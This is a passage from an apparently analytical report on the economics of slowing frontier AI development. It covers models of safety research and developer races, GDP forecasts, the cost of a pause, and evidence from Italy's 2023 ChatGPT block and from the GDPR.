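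The more serious weakness is how productive Gan assumes safety research to be. Gan derives this productivity from the worked example, treating the fall in risk from 75 to 40 percent as the effect of a 12-month pause. This implies that a year of safety research at the usual 5 percent share removes 64 percent of the danger from every later AI model. Safety costs little in Gan's analysis partly because of this assumption.

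If safety research is less productive than assumed, delays grow quickly. Slowing the developer just enough to stay under the cap causes a delay of 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the danger, because people spend longer with each dangerous model. Gan's version of the minimum shares then raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and the rule about older models raises it by 16.8. A year's pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because computing power accumulates in the meantime and the developer later passes through the most dangerous stages faster. This benefit would shrink or reverse if very rapid progress were disproportionately dangerous.

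Learn-then-replay also relies on early safety research remaining useful for much stronger models. If half the knowledge loses its value, the plan works only if safety research is more productive than Gan assumes. Leike raised the same doubt about alignment techniques that work on present models.

The overall level of danger matters less for whether the promises are feasible. Gan repeats the calculation with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, and the required productivity stays the same because Gan lowers the cap in proportion. If a regulator kept the original cap, it would be easier to meet when the risk is lower.

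### Who gives up the computing power

More computing power for safety has to come from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two. Taking it from customers reduces their service but doesn't delay new models. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their current share but wait longer for better models and for the computing power that capability research would release once it was finished.

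The main case allows customers to lose up to 11.5 percent of the services they would receive during the 18 months of full-speed development, or about two months' worth. If the developer spreads the extra safety work evenly, safety's share of computing power rises from 5 to 14.8 percent and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. If it does most of the work early, the risk falls to 51 percent. Customers lose less from early work because models are weaker and there is less computing power to give up, and early work protects against everything that follows. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, safety work within the same limit lowers it to 14 percent.

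The 11.5 percent covers only 18 months, so it is not comparable with the 13 percent cost of the stricter learn-then-replay plan. Over five years, it amounts to 0.37 percent of services. The table converts larger budgets in the same way and compares them with the two learn-then-replay plans. Every row assumes that safety research is as productive as Gan assumes.

| Plan | Delay to new models | Services lost over five years | Risk of catastrophe |
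|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | None | 75% |
| Customers give up 11.5% of services during development | None | 0.37% | 51% |
| Customers give up 34.5% | None | 1.1% | 36% |
| Customers give up 69.1% | None | 2.2% | 30% |
| Safety research only for 7.5 months, then replay | 7.5 months | 4.1% | 8% |
| Safety research only for 12 months, then replay with all spare computing power on safety | 12 months | 13% | 2% |

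The first reductions in risk cost by far the least and do not require a slower frontier, but getting the risk below 10 percent does require delay in these examples. The order of the rows is more reliable than the numbers, which depend on how productive safety research is assumed to be.

Whether it costs less to take computing power from customers or from capability research depends on how much customers gain when development finishes. In the main case, taking it from customers costs less if they could use more than 63.5 percent of the total once capability research ends, because slowing that research would postpone a large improvement in service. Below that share, slowing capability research costs less for the same reduction in risk.

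The answer also depends on how much computing power capability research uses now. If its share is above about 64 percent, slowing it is the cheaper choice however much computing power customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts suggest that leading developers may be above that threshold. Gan calculates from the accounts that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. This includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the share for capability research could still be below 64 percent.

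This matters for the cost of restriction because a rule that takes computing power from capability research delays improvements but need not reduce current services. At the main budget, taking the computing power from research or from customer services gives similar results when the developer times the safety work well. Allowing cuts to research as well as to services lowers the remaining risk by at most about one percentage point. It helps more with larger budgets, because little computing power is left to take from services.

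### Why a small handicap matters in a race

Both of these papers model a single developer that obeys the regulator, and they represent its rivals only by a fixed limit on delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) replaces that limit with three developers who compete for commercial leadership. Each chooses how much computing power to put into capability research. A developer whose model arrives early is more likely to win but not certain to, because customers can switch to a later model.

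In the main case, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5, and a one-month head start multiplies them by about 1.08. If three developers are level and one spends an extra month on safety, its chance of winning falls from 33.3 to 31.7 percent. If leadership were worth $1 trillion (an invented figure), that month would cost the developer about $16 billion in expected winnings. The direct cost of the safety work could be far smaller, so a safety tax measured only in salaries and computing power can greatly understate what a competing developer gives up.

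The developer also receives only part of the benefit. Suppose that when all three wait a month, the total hazard falls by 3 percentage points. A developer that waits alone lowers it by only about 1 point, because the other two models are still coming. Gan combines these effects in a condition for accepting one more month of delay:

V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here V is the reduction in total hazard when everyone waits a month, N is the number of developers and r is the monthly discount rate. κ (kappa) measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner. With three developers, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, κ at 7.5 percent and half the value going to the winner, the right side is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent. If one rule binds all three, no developer falls behind by waiting and each counts the full reduction in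 hazard, so a month's delay is worthwhile once V reaches 0.25 percent.

The gap between 8.3 and 0.25 percent puts a number on the prisoner's dilemma that Jones described.

| Situation | Months of development | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 18 | 75% |
| One nearly stops capability research and the others respond | Differs by developer | 57% |
| A common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 30 | 47% |
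| Developers choose separately, but speed does not help them win | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 69 | 6% |

When one of three developers nearly stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The resulting reduction in risk is 27 percent of what it would be if all three showed the same restraint.

The 69 months are best for the developers' own final payoffs, which leave out revenue along the way and whatever the public loses by waiting, so they are not a recommendation. They would also mean a delay of more than four years, far longer than the one year that the AI Futures Project thinks the United States can spare on its own. For a purely American rule, the more relevant result is the fall from 75 to 47 percent with a 12-month limit.

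The model assumes, rather than shows, that developers are racing this hard. Gan sets the value of a head start at whatever level makes racing developers put half their computing power into capability research. With a full-speed risk of 25 percent, a common rule lowers the risk to about 4 percent, but a racing developer would accept a month's delay that reduced the hazard by as little as 1.7 percent. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race.

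In the main version of Gan's model, more competitors make the race faster. The risk is 53 percent with two developers, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) reach a related result in a model where firms choose once how to divide their resources between speed and safety. As Gan describes it, splitting the industry among more firms moves a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Developers in that model neglect safety most when the industry is fragmented. In Gan's model, each new developer adds its own computing power. If each also adds its own danger, individual developers may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan tested.

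### What cheaper safety changes in a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman made the basic argument about racing in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In Gan's summary, they showed how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. Developers can accept a substantial safety tax if being first is worth little, but even a small tax in time or performance may be too much if it is worth a great deal. Reducing the tax helps because a developer gives up less of its chance of winning for the same amount of safety.

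Developers may use part of an improvement in safety methods to build more capable models instead of safer ones. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on computing power, $20 million of it on safety, and someone finds a way to get the same protection for $10 million. The developer can keep spending $20 million on safety and become safer, or spend $10 million and put the other $10 million into a more capable model. Competition pushes it towards the second choice. Jensen and colleagues (2023) study this kind of decision in a race between developers who buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. They examine how the price of computing power and subsidies for safety affect the outcome. In such a race, developers neglect safety when a little more performance would add more to their expected winnings than a little more safety would protect.

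Gan estimates how much competition would offset gains in the productivity of safety research. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and developers kept their present pace, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But developers would then have less to fear from moving fast, so they would raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent of computing power, and the risk would fall only to 66 percent. For larger improvements, faster racing undoes between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk. More productive safety research is nearly the same as a lower safety tax, since it lets a developer reach a given level of safety with less computing power.

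Requiring developers to devote more computing power to safety has a similar weakness if they remain free to speed up. In the model, raising every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk to 54 percent, while capability research takes all the remaining computing power. Adding a common speed limit lowers the risk to 4 percent. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The voluntary accord commits them to safety controls and outside audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that it could reduce risk but would not slow the race.

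Reducing the danger may even prolong a race that would otherwise stop. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) study two firms that choose how fast to advance while the level of capability that counts as safe rises over time. A disaster would harm both firms. According to Gan, they find that the firms can race indefinitely when the risk is low, but not when it is high. A technique that made racing less dangerous without making it safe could therefore remove one of the firms' reasons to slow down. Slowing down together is also harder if each firm can hide its progress.

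Cheaper safety still lowers the risk in every case that Gan reports, even after developers speed up. But the case for restriction depends on how much danger remains, even if a safety technique costs developers nothing. In Gan's model, doubling the productivity of safety research leaves a 44 percent risk of catastrophe when developers race. A common rule that imposes a one-year delay, with no improvement in safety research, leaves about the same risk, 47 percent.

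## Forecasts of the output lost to a pause

An estimate of how much GDP a pause would cost depends on how much AI will add to economic growth and what share of that addition requires models that don't exist yet. Existing models would stay in service, so apart from any short-run loss of investment, a pause can cost no more than the gains that only new models could deliver. If AI would raise output by 2 percent by some date, and today's models could supply half of that, a pause would cost at most the other 1 percent.

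The size of that share depends partly on what companies may still do with the models they have. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, imagines a fairly permissive pause. Developers could keep adjusting existing models, using perhaps a hundredth of the original training compute each year. They could also improve the software around the models and run data centres more efficiently, and other businesses could reorganise their work to use AI better. Guthmann asks how much growth would be lost under such a pause and says he has seen no great analysis of the question. Forecasts of AI's total effect on growth are much easier to find.

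### How much AI may add to growth

Many economists estimate the effect task by task. If a task accounts for 1 percent of the economy's costs and AI makes it 10 percent cheaper, productivity across the whole economy rises by about 0.1 percent. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, apply this idea to the United States. Their approximation is

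productivity gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks AI can affect × share of that work done with AI × saving on each task

In the middle scenario, called substantial change, AI can affect 30 percent of tasks by the start of 2030, and people use it for 40 percent of that work. Each use lowers the cost of the task by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, or about 36 percent. With labour's share of income at 60 percent, productivity rises by 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. GDP rises by 8.3 percent compared with an economy without AI, because machines take over some of the work and businesses invest in more machines.

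Daron Acemoglu, whose model of gradual adoption appears above, used the same method to make an influential low estimate. He expects AI to add about 0.9 to 1.6 percent to American GDP over ten years, because he thinks it will be profitable for only a small share of tasks in that time. In Korinek and colleagues' scenario of modest change, people use AI for 4 percent of all work, and the gain reaches 1.6 percent by 2030. In the central case of Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of AI*, AI raises American productivity by around 3.5 percent over the next decade.

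Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7 percent over ten years. The bank's economists also expected the technology to add about 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States, which would raise productivity by 16 percent if sustained for a decade. The 7 percent figure is lower because it covers the whole world.

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP is 32.4 percent higher by 2030 than it would be without AI, and the economy is growing by 15.4 percent a year. Each input is at most three times as large as in the modest scenario. AI can affect 50 percent of tasks instead of 20 percent, people use it for 60 percent of that work instead of 20 percent, and the logarithmic saving is 0.80 instead of 0.30. But the formula multiplies the inputs, so the productivity gain is about 20 times as large. Moderate disagreement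 about each input can therefore lead to very different forecasts. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, and according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some of the economists who reviewed the work thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment.

Dario Amodei has suggested that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, though they say they are not making a forecast. Growth of 4.7 percent would already double the economy in 15 years, while 16.6 percent would multiply it by ten. They point out that nothing in standard growth theory rules out double-digit rates. Reaching them soon, however, would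 require several things at once:

- AI would have to automate work quickly across the whole economy.
- People would have to keep spending heavily on what it automates, rather than on personal services or scarce physical goods.
- There would have to be buyers for the extra output and companies willing to invest in producing it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks would have to leave most of the gains intact.
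- Automated research would have to speed up technology enormously.

The condition about cyberattacks complicates the case against restriction, because a rule that prevented serious attacks could protect some of the growth that critics fear losing.

The table converts the estimates to extra growth per year, assuming the economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI. The first three rows are averages over a decade. The rows for Korinek and colleagues' scenarios are for 2030 alone, and AI adds less to growth in the several years before that.

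| Forecast | Result | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | GDP 0.9–1.6% higher after ten years | 0.1–0.2 points |
| Oxford Economics, central case | Productivity 3.5% higher after ten years | 0.3 points |
| Goldman Sachs | World GDP 7% higher after ten years | 0.7 points |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest change | Growth of 2.4% in 2030 | 0.4 points |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | Growth of 4–5% a year | 2–3 points |
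| Korinek and colleagues, substantial change | Growth of 5.4% in 2030 | 3.4 points |
| Amodei | Growth of 10–15% a year | 8–13 points |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme change | Growth of 15.4% in 2030 | 13.4 points |

Economic data so far do little to narrow this range. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds that AI's effect on total productivity still appears small. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues nevertheless think large and lasting effects are likely, and note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Small effects today could mean that AI will never matter much or that businesses have barely begun to use it. Even Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios stay close together until the end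 of 2027.

### How much of the gain depends on new models

If businesses have barely begun to use AI, existing models may have a lot left to contribute. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues that AI frozen at today's capabilities would still bring a transformation on the scale of the internet over 20 years, according to a summary of an interview with him by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). A writer at Semafor likewise thinks existing capabilities could support years of innovation and growth, given more data centres and other infrastructure.

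Both comments arose from a discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan for the United States and China to slow AI together and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under the plan, GDP is rising by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33. AI keeps improving until the mid-2030s and pauses only once it outperforms top human experts. Most of the growth would come from systems that a pause today would prevent, so it isn't evidence about what today's models can do.

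An effect on the scale of the internet is also small compared with many of the forecasts. In Anthropic's modest scenario, which it compares to the internet, AI adds 0.4 percentage points to growth in 2030. If today's models added that much every year for 20 years, output would end up about 8 percent higher, which would be well worth having. Someone who shares Acemoglu's expectations might conclude that a pause costs almost nothing, while someone who expects growth of 10 percent a year would conclude that a lasting pause gives up nearly all of the gain from AI.

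Korinek and colleagues' inputs allow a rough estimate of how much of the productivity gain from AI depends on new models. They put the tasks that AI could affect in mid-2026 at 14 percent of the total, and the logarithmic saving per task at between 0.30 and 0.45, depending on the scenario. If a pause froze both at those levels but businesses kept adopting AI as fast as they would have without a pause, today's models would deliver 70 percent of the productivity gain by 2030 in the modest scenario, 36 percent in the substantial one and 16 percent in the extreme one, with the rest depending on new models.

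The 14 percent probably understates what existing models can do, because it comes from records of how people used Anthropic's Claude in late 2025. The figure counts tasks at half weight if Claude only assisted, and leaves out tasks for which people rarely used it. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues instead rated which tasks language models could speed up, often with software that nobody had yet built. The scenarios' figures for 2030, 20 to 50 percent of tasks, span the range of those ratings. If today's models could already handle all of these tasks with the right software, the only loss from a pause would be the improvement in the saving per task.

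| Scenario | Gain that depends on new models, if today's can affect 14% of tasks | Gain that depends on new models, if today's can affect all the tasks in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Modest change | 30% | 0% |
| Substantial change | 64% | 22% |
| Extreme change | 84% | 44% |

These percentages come from the approximate formula and apply to productivity, so they are only a rough guide to GDP. They may also be too low, because better models are one reason businesses adopt AI. A company that found an AI assistant unreliable might wait for the next version, which would not arrive during a pause. But a pause could also free computing power for customers, which would make existing models cheaper to use.

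Anthropic researchers are more optimistic about existing models. According to TIME, they calculated that these models could raise American labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year if businesses fully adopted them over a decade, roughly doubling the recent rate. But they inferred the time saved from people's conversations with Claude. Korinek and colleagues, one of whom worked on both papers, start from savings about a quarter as large, based on field trials and on companies that lead in using AI. With those savings, existing models would add about 0.45 points a year, close to the internet-sized effect that Kokotajlo describes.

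New models are also worth less if they might cause serious harm. RAND compares a world in which AI only assists people with one in which autonomous systems can fully replace workers. It treats the second as an upper limit on the economic gains because the comparison assumes that developers have solved the safety problems. Korinek and colleagues also leave out catastrophes, so measuring a pause against their scenarios may overstate its cost, just as Gan's comparison with full-speed development may.

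### What a one-year delay would cost

The growth lost to a delay is the growth AI would add multiplied by the share of it that depends on new models. If the economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, then AI adds 0.4 percentage points a year in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario (2.4 percent growth), 2.5 points in Moll and Imas's baseline (4.5 percent), and 10 points if growth reaches 12 percent, which is within Amodei's range. If half of the addition depends on new models, a one-year delay under Moll and Imas's baseline lowers that year's growth by 1.25 points, from 4.5 to 3.25 percent.

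The table gives the resulting gap in annual output at the end of the year, as a percentage of output at the start. The dollar figures are based on an assumed US output of $31 trillion a year.

| Growth forecast | 25% depends on new models | 50% depends on new models | 80% depends on new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (2.4%) | 0.1% ($31 billion) | 0.2% ($62 billion) | 0.3% ($99 billion) |
| Middle (4.5%) | 0.6% ($194 billion) | 1.25% ($388 billion) | 2% ($620 billion) |
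| High (12%) | 2.5% ($775 billion) | 5% ($1.6 trillion) | 8% ($2.5 trillion) |

The low forecast needs little progress in AI, so a pause should leave most of its gain intact. Growth of 12 percent would require systems far beyond today's, so a pause would eliminate most of it. The most likely combinations therefore run along the diagonal, from 0.1 percent of output at the top left to 8 percent at the bottom right. This makes the expected cost of a pause more sensitive to the growth forecast than it would be if a pause took the same share of the gain under every forecast.

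The loss continues after the pause. If growth returns to 4.5 percent but never exceeds it, the economy stays behind by about a year's worth of gains from new models. In the middle case, where half the gain depends on new models, the gap adds up to about $4.8 trillion over the ten years after the pause, without discounting later years. The same calculation gives about $350 billion for the top-left case and $44 trillion for the bottom-right one.

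At the rate Jones used to value lives, the top-left loss would be worth accepting if the pause lowered each American's chance of being killed by AI by about 1 in 10,000. The middle loss would require a reduction of about 1 in 750, and the bottom-right loss about 1 in 80. A reduction of 1 in 80 is a lot to expect from a one-year pause, even for someone who takes the danger seriously. But AI also advances fastest in that case, so the danger may be greater.

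The economy may instead catch up. Researchers would still have ideas during a pause, and chips would accumulate, so developers might improve their models unusually fast afterwards. If the gap in the middle case closed steadily over three years, the loss after the pause would be a little under $600 billion instead of $4.8 trillion. But catching up quickly could also bring back the danger. Kokotajlo warns in the same interview that if an agreement to slow down collapsed after several years, developers could race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Under his group's plan, countries would therefore destroy the data centres built since the agreement if it broke down. That would slow a renewed race, but it would also remove much of the capacity that could help the economy catch up.

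Opponents of a pause argue that even small losses of growth compound, which is true if growth stays lower. An economy that grows by 4 percent a year instead of 4.5 is about 9 percent smaller after 20 years. A single year's delay doesn't compound, because the gap remains roughly constant as a percentage of output once growth recovers. The argument is stronger against a pause that governments keep extending, or one that leads to rules that permanently slow AI.

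Opponents also argue that the cost of stopping AI will rise as it comes to account for more of the economy's growth. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, growth is still near its normal rate in 2026 and reaches 5.4 percent in 2030, so delaying the 2030 gains by a year would cost much more than delaying the 2026 gains. Pausing earlier doesn't necessarily avoid this higher cost, because a pause in 2027 could push back all later growth by a year, including the large gains. Businesses take time to adopt new models, so much of the loss would appear in GDP only after the pause had ended.

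### The short-run loss of investment

A pause could reduce GDP much sooner by cutting spending on data centres. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios don't include the demand that this construction creates, so that lost demand needs a separate estimate. According to NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*, Bloomberg Economics calculated that AI-related investment accounted for about half of the roughly 2 percent growth in American GDP over the past year.

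Other estimates of AI investment's share of economic growth are as low as a fifth, and the treatment of imports could explain a gap of that size. GDP counts only what a country produces, so when an American company buys a Taiwanese chip, economists add the purchase as investment and subtract it as an import. Suppose AI investment rises by $310 billion in a year, or 1 percent of GDP, while the whole economy grows by 2 percent. Before imports are subtracted, the increase accounts for half of growth. If 60 percent of it is spent on imported equipment, subtracting those imports leaves about 0.4 points, or a fifth of growth. Estimates also differ in whether they include power supply and software, and in how much of the money they assume companies would otherwise have invested in something else.

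Investment contributes to growth only while it is rising. If AI investment goes from 2 to 3 percent of GDP, it adds a percentage point to that year's growth, before subtracting imports. If it then stays at 3 percent, it adds almost nothing, and if it falls back to 2 percent, it subtracts a point. A pause that only stopped investment from rising could remove almost all of its contribution to growth, even if construction continued at a record level.

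Neil Shearing, chief economist at the consultancy Capital Economics, estimated that a pullback in AI investment could take about 0.3 percentage points off American growth, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). His colleague Stephen Brown thought a recession unlikely as long as demand for AI services held up. Data centres take a long time to build, so companies would have reason to finish those already under way. Much of the hardware comes from abroad, and technology companies have hired relatively few people, so fewer American jobs are at risk. Shearing thought equipment suppliers, particularly Taiwan and South Korea, would suffer more.

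This analysis covered an ordinary pullback, and a pause could be worse in some respects. Brown listed restrictions on building data centres as a separate risk to investment and warned that falling share prices could reduce household spending. Some AI shares weakened in September 2026 amid calls for a slowdown. A pause that still allowed the use of existing models would meet Brown's condition about demand more easily than one that limited it. In either case, any fall in investment that would have happened anyway is not a loss from the pause. Capital Economics already expected AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and decline in 2028.

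Adding lost investment to the lost benefits of AI would also overstate the cost of a pause. Companies pay for a data centre to get later output. If a pause cancels it, the country loses that output but keeps the electricity, materials and labour for other uses. The short-run damage comes mainly from workers and equipment that stand idle until they are employed elsewhere.

### Why models of a pause can disagree so widely

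Peter McCluskey, a private investor, has modelled how a pause would affect share prices, partly out of concern for his own holdings. He imagines that an international agency limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028, slowing progress to a fifth of its unrestricted speed. In his central case, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, immediately falls by 27.8 percent and is still down 17.6 percent a year later.

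McCluskey acknowledges that the numbers depend on fairly arbitrary assumptions. One of the most important is the share of AI's near-term value that requires new training runs, which he sets at 25, 50 and 80 percent. The fall is 22.2 percent at the lowest share and 31.2 percent at the highest. If he also varies how central AI is to economic growth, the range widens to 18.9–35.9 percent. All these figures assume that, without a pause, investors would expect GDP growth to reach 30 percent a year by 2040, far above most of the forecasts described here.

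The length of the pause hardly matters in his model. The index falls by 27.5 percent if the pause lasts one year and by 29.6 percent if it lasts four. This is because he assumes governments would keep regulating AI after the pause and hold progress to half its unrestricted rate. Most of the predicted fall therefore comes from his assumptions about later regulation and about how investors react at first.

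The model's estimates of the total loss also contradict one another. The estimated present value of lost AI revenue is $112 trillion, and the resulting fall in the value of AI companies is $840 trillion. But in the model's breakdown by sector, AI companies lose about $16 trillion, and the model's estimate for the value of the entire S&P 500 before the pause is $72 trillion.

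## What happened when AI was restricted or a slowdown was announced

McCluskey's model depends on guesses about how people would respond to a restriction. Some real events show how people have responded, although none was a pause on frontier models. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. The European Union (EU) has enforced a strict privacy law since 2018 and is phasing in a law on AI. In September 2026, the heads of several leading developers called for a slowdown.

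### Programmers during Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, because it saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train models. OpenAI then cut off ChatGPT for users there. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding an age check and letting users object to the use of their data in training.

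The block was a natural experiment, meaning a real event that affects one group but not a similar one. It came without warning, for reasons unrelated to the economy, and applied only in Italy, so researchers could compare changes there with changes in similar countries over the same weeks. If output fell by 5 percent in Italy and rose by 1 percent in France, for example, they would estimate that the block reduced output by about 6 percent.

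Three papers do this for programmers, many of whom leave a dated public record of their work on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France, and reported that the output of Italian programmers fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered.

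That figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. On an average day, only about 2.4 percent of the programmers who listed an employer or other organisation published a release, and the block lowered this by about 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their activity did not change significantly. Programmers who listed no organisation showed no significant change on any measure.

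A year later, the same economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They used a larger sample of over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at the four working days on either side of the block. They found no significant effect on the overall quantity or quality of output, but Italian programmers resolved fewer of the problems reported in their projects.

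In the first two working days without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted a larger share of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing these programmers down. They cite a test in which 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions contained errors, and users overlooked those errors 39 percent of the time. But they can't rule out that ChatGPT had just been a distraction.

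*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered a much longer period and reached a different conclusion. It tracked 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the block, four during it and four after. Productivity, measured as the sum of new projects, code changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4 percent in Italy during the block. The number of programming languages that people used for the first time fell by 8.4 percent. Less experienced programmers gained the most productivity from having ChatGPT, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

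Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the length of the periods studied. Software takes weeks to design, write and test, so four days may be too short to show a loss. This is plausible, and it makes their 6.4 percent the better estimate of how much a month without ChatGPT reduced activity. The average Italian in the sample recorded only about six actions a week, so the loss is still small, at roughly one and a half actions per person over the whole block. The counts also don't measure how valuable each action was.

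They also report that restoring access to ChatGPT raised knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, by 9.6 percent. But their equation compares the weeks after the block with the weeks before it, when Italians also had access, so something else must explain at least part of the increase.

These estimates probably understate the economic cost of a fully effective block, because people found ways around this one. On the first working day, Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 percentage points on Google's relative scale. The number of Italians using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9 percent that week. Kreitmeir and Raschky originally thought the time spent on such workarounds explained the brief fall in releases. Programmers could also keep using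 GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology.

### Share prices during the block

Investors seem to have reacted more strongly than programmers did. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared 228 listed Italian companies with 228 companies elsewhere in Europe, matched by industry, size and profitability. It classed companies in information and in professional, scientific and technical services as highly exposed to ChatGPT, which can help with many of their tasks. Over the four weeks, the highly exposed Italian companies lost about 9 percent of their value relative to the comparison group.

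A 9 percent fall is too large to be the cost of a month without ChatGPT. If a company is worth 15 times its yearly profit, 9 percent of its value is about 16 months' profit, and the block wiped out far less than that. The exposed companies also did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the block may have damaged confidence in the long-run prospects of such companies in Italy, since investors remained unsure how Europe would regulate AI. If so, most of the 9 percent reflects fear of later rules, as does most of the fall in McCluskey's model.

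The result also has weaknesses. It comes from a working paper and does not appear in the abstract of the peer-reviewed article that followed, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). That article concentrates on financial analysts. Analysts based in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the block than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and their forecasts became less accurate.

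The Italian stock market as a whole showed no significant reaction. Gains at some companies may have offset losses at others, because a tool that helps new companies compete threatens established ones. Consistent with this, younger and smaller Italian companies did about 7 percent worse than older and larger ones. An estimate based only on the most exposed companies would therefore exaggerate the cost to the country.

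### Why the block was unlike a pause

Italy's four-week block took away a tool people were already using, whereas a pause on training would leave existing tools in service and withhold better ones. Much of the harm in Italy came from sudden disruption, because people had to change how they worked or find a way around the block. A pause on training would cause little such disruption, and the Italian block can't show how much the missing improvements would be worth.

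The block is more informative about limits on use, but it is still a poor guide to what a similar rule would cost today, because ChatGPT was only four months old at the time and few businesses depended on it. A national block on all leading AI services in 2026 would leave people with fewer substitutes and interrupt far more work.

### Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, and economists have studied it extensively. It limits what companies may do with personal data and applies to any company that handles the data of EU residents, wherever the company is based. It shows how a lasting rule can affect products that nobody has built yet, though it doesn't target AI in particular.

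Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Android app store between 2016 and 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new apps fell by 47.2 percent. From these changes, they estimated that the law would eventually reduce consumer surplus from apps (the value people get from them beyond what they pay) by 32 percent.

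The loss of new apps matters more for this estimate than the loss of old ones. Developers know how many people use their existing apps, so they mostly withdraw unpopular ones, but nobody knows which new apps will succeed. If 10 of every 1,000 new apps become popular and a rule halves the number that developers launch, about five of the popular ones will be missing too. Consistent with this, the number of apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps.

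A budget for lawyers and paperwork would not include this loss. An AI rule could cause a similar loss if it discouraged many small experiments, a few of which would have become valuable products. This is less of a concern for a rule that applies only to the few companies training frontier models, although it could still affect other businesses that build products on those models.

However, the size of the effect is in serious doubt. In their reply, *Response*, the Oxford computer scientists Kollnig and Binns (2022) point out that the study has no comparison group. The GDPR applies worldwide, so apps it did not affect are hard to find. They suggest comparing Google's store with Apple's, which had to follow the same law. Apple's app count stayed level in the quarter when the law took effect and fell by only about 3 percent in the next, continuing an earlier decline.

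They think the main cause was Google's first large-scale removal of outdated, copied and low-quality apps. More than 116,000 apps vanished from its store in a single day, more than a month before the law took effect. Google was also improving its review of new apps, which could explain part of the fall in launches. Janßen and colleagues had considered changes in Google's policies but concluded that these came too early or too late to explain why apps suddenly disappeared in 2018.

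The GDPR caused some of the losses. When Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. The survey left out developers who had already quit. Kollnig and Binns also accept that the law may have made some apps unviable. But the evidence doesn't support attributing the loss of a third of the apps entirely to the GDPR.

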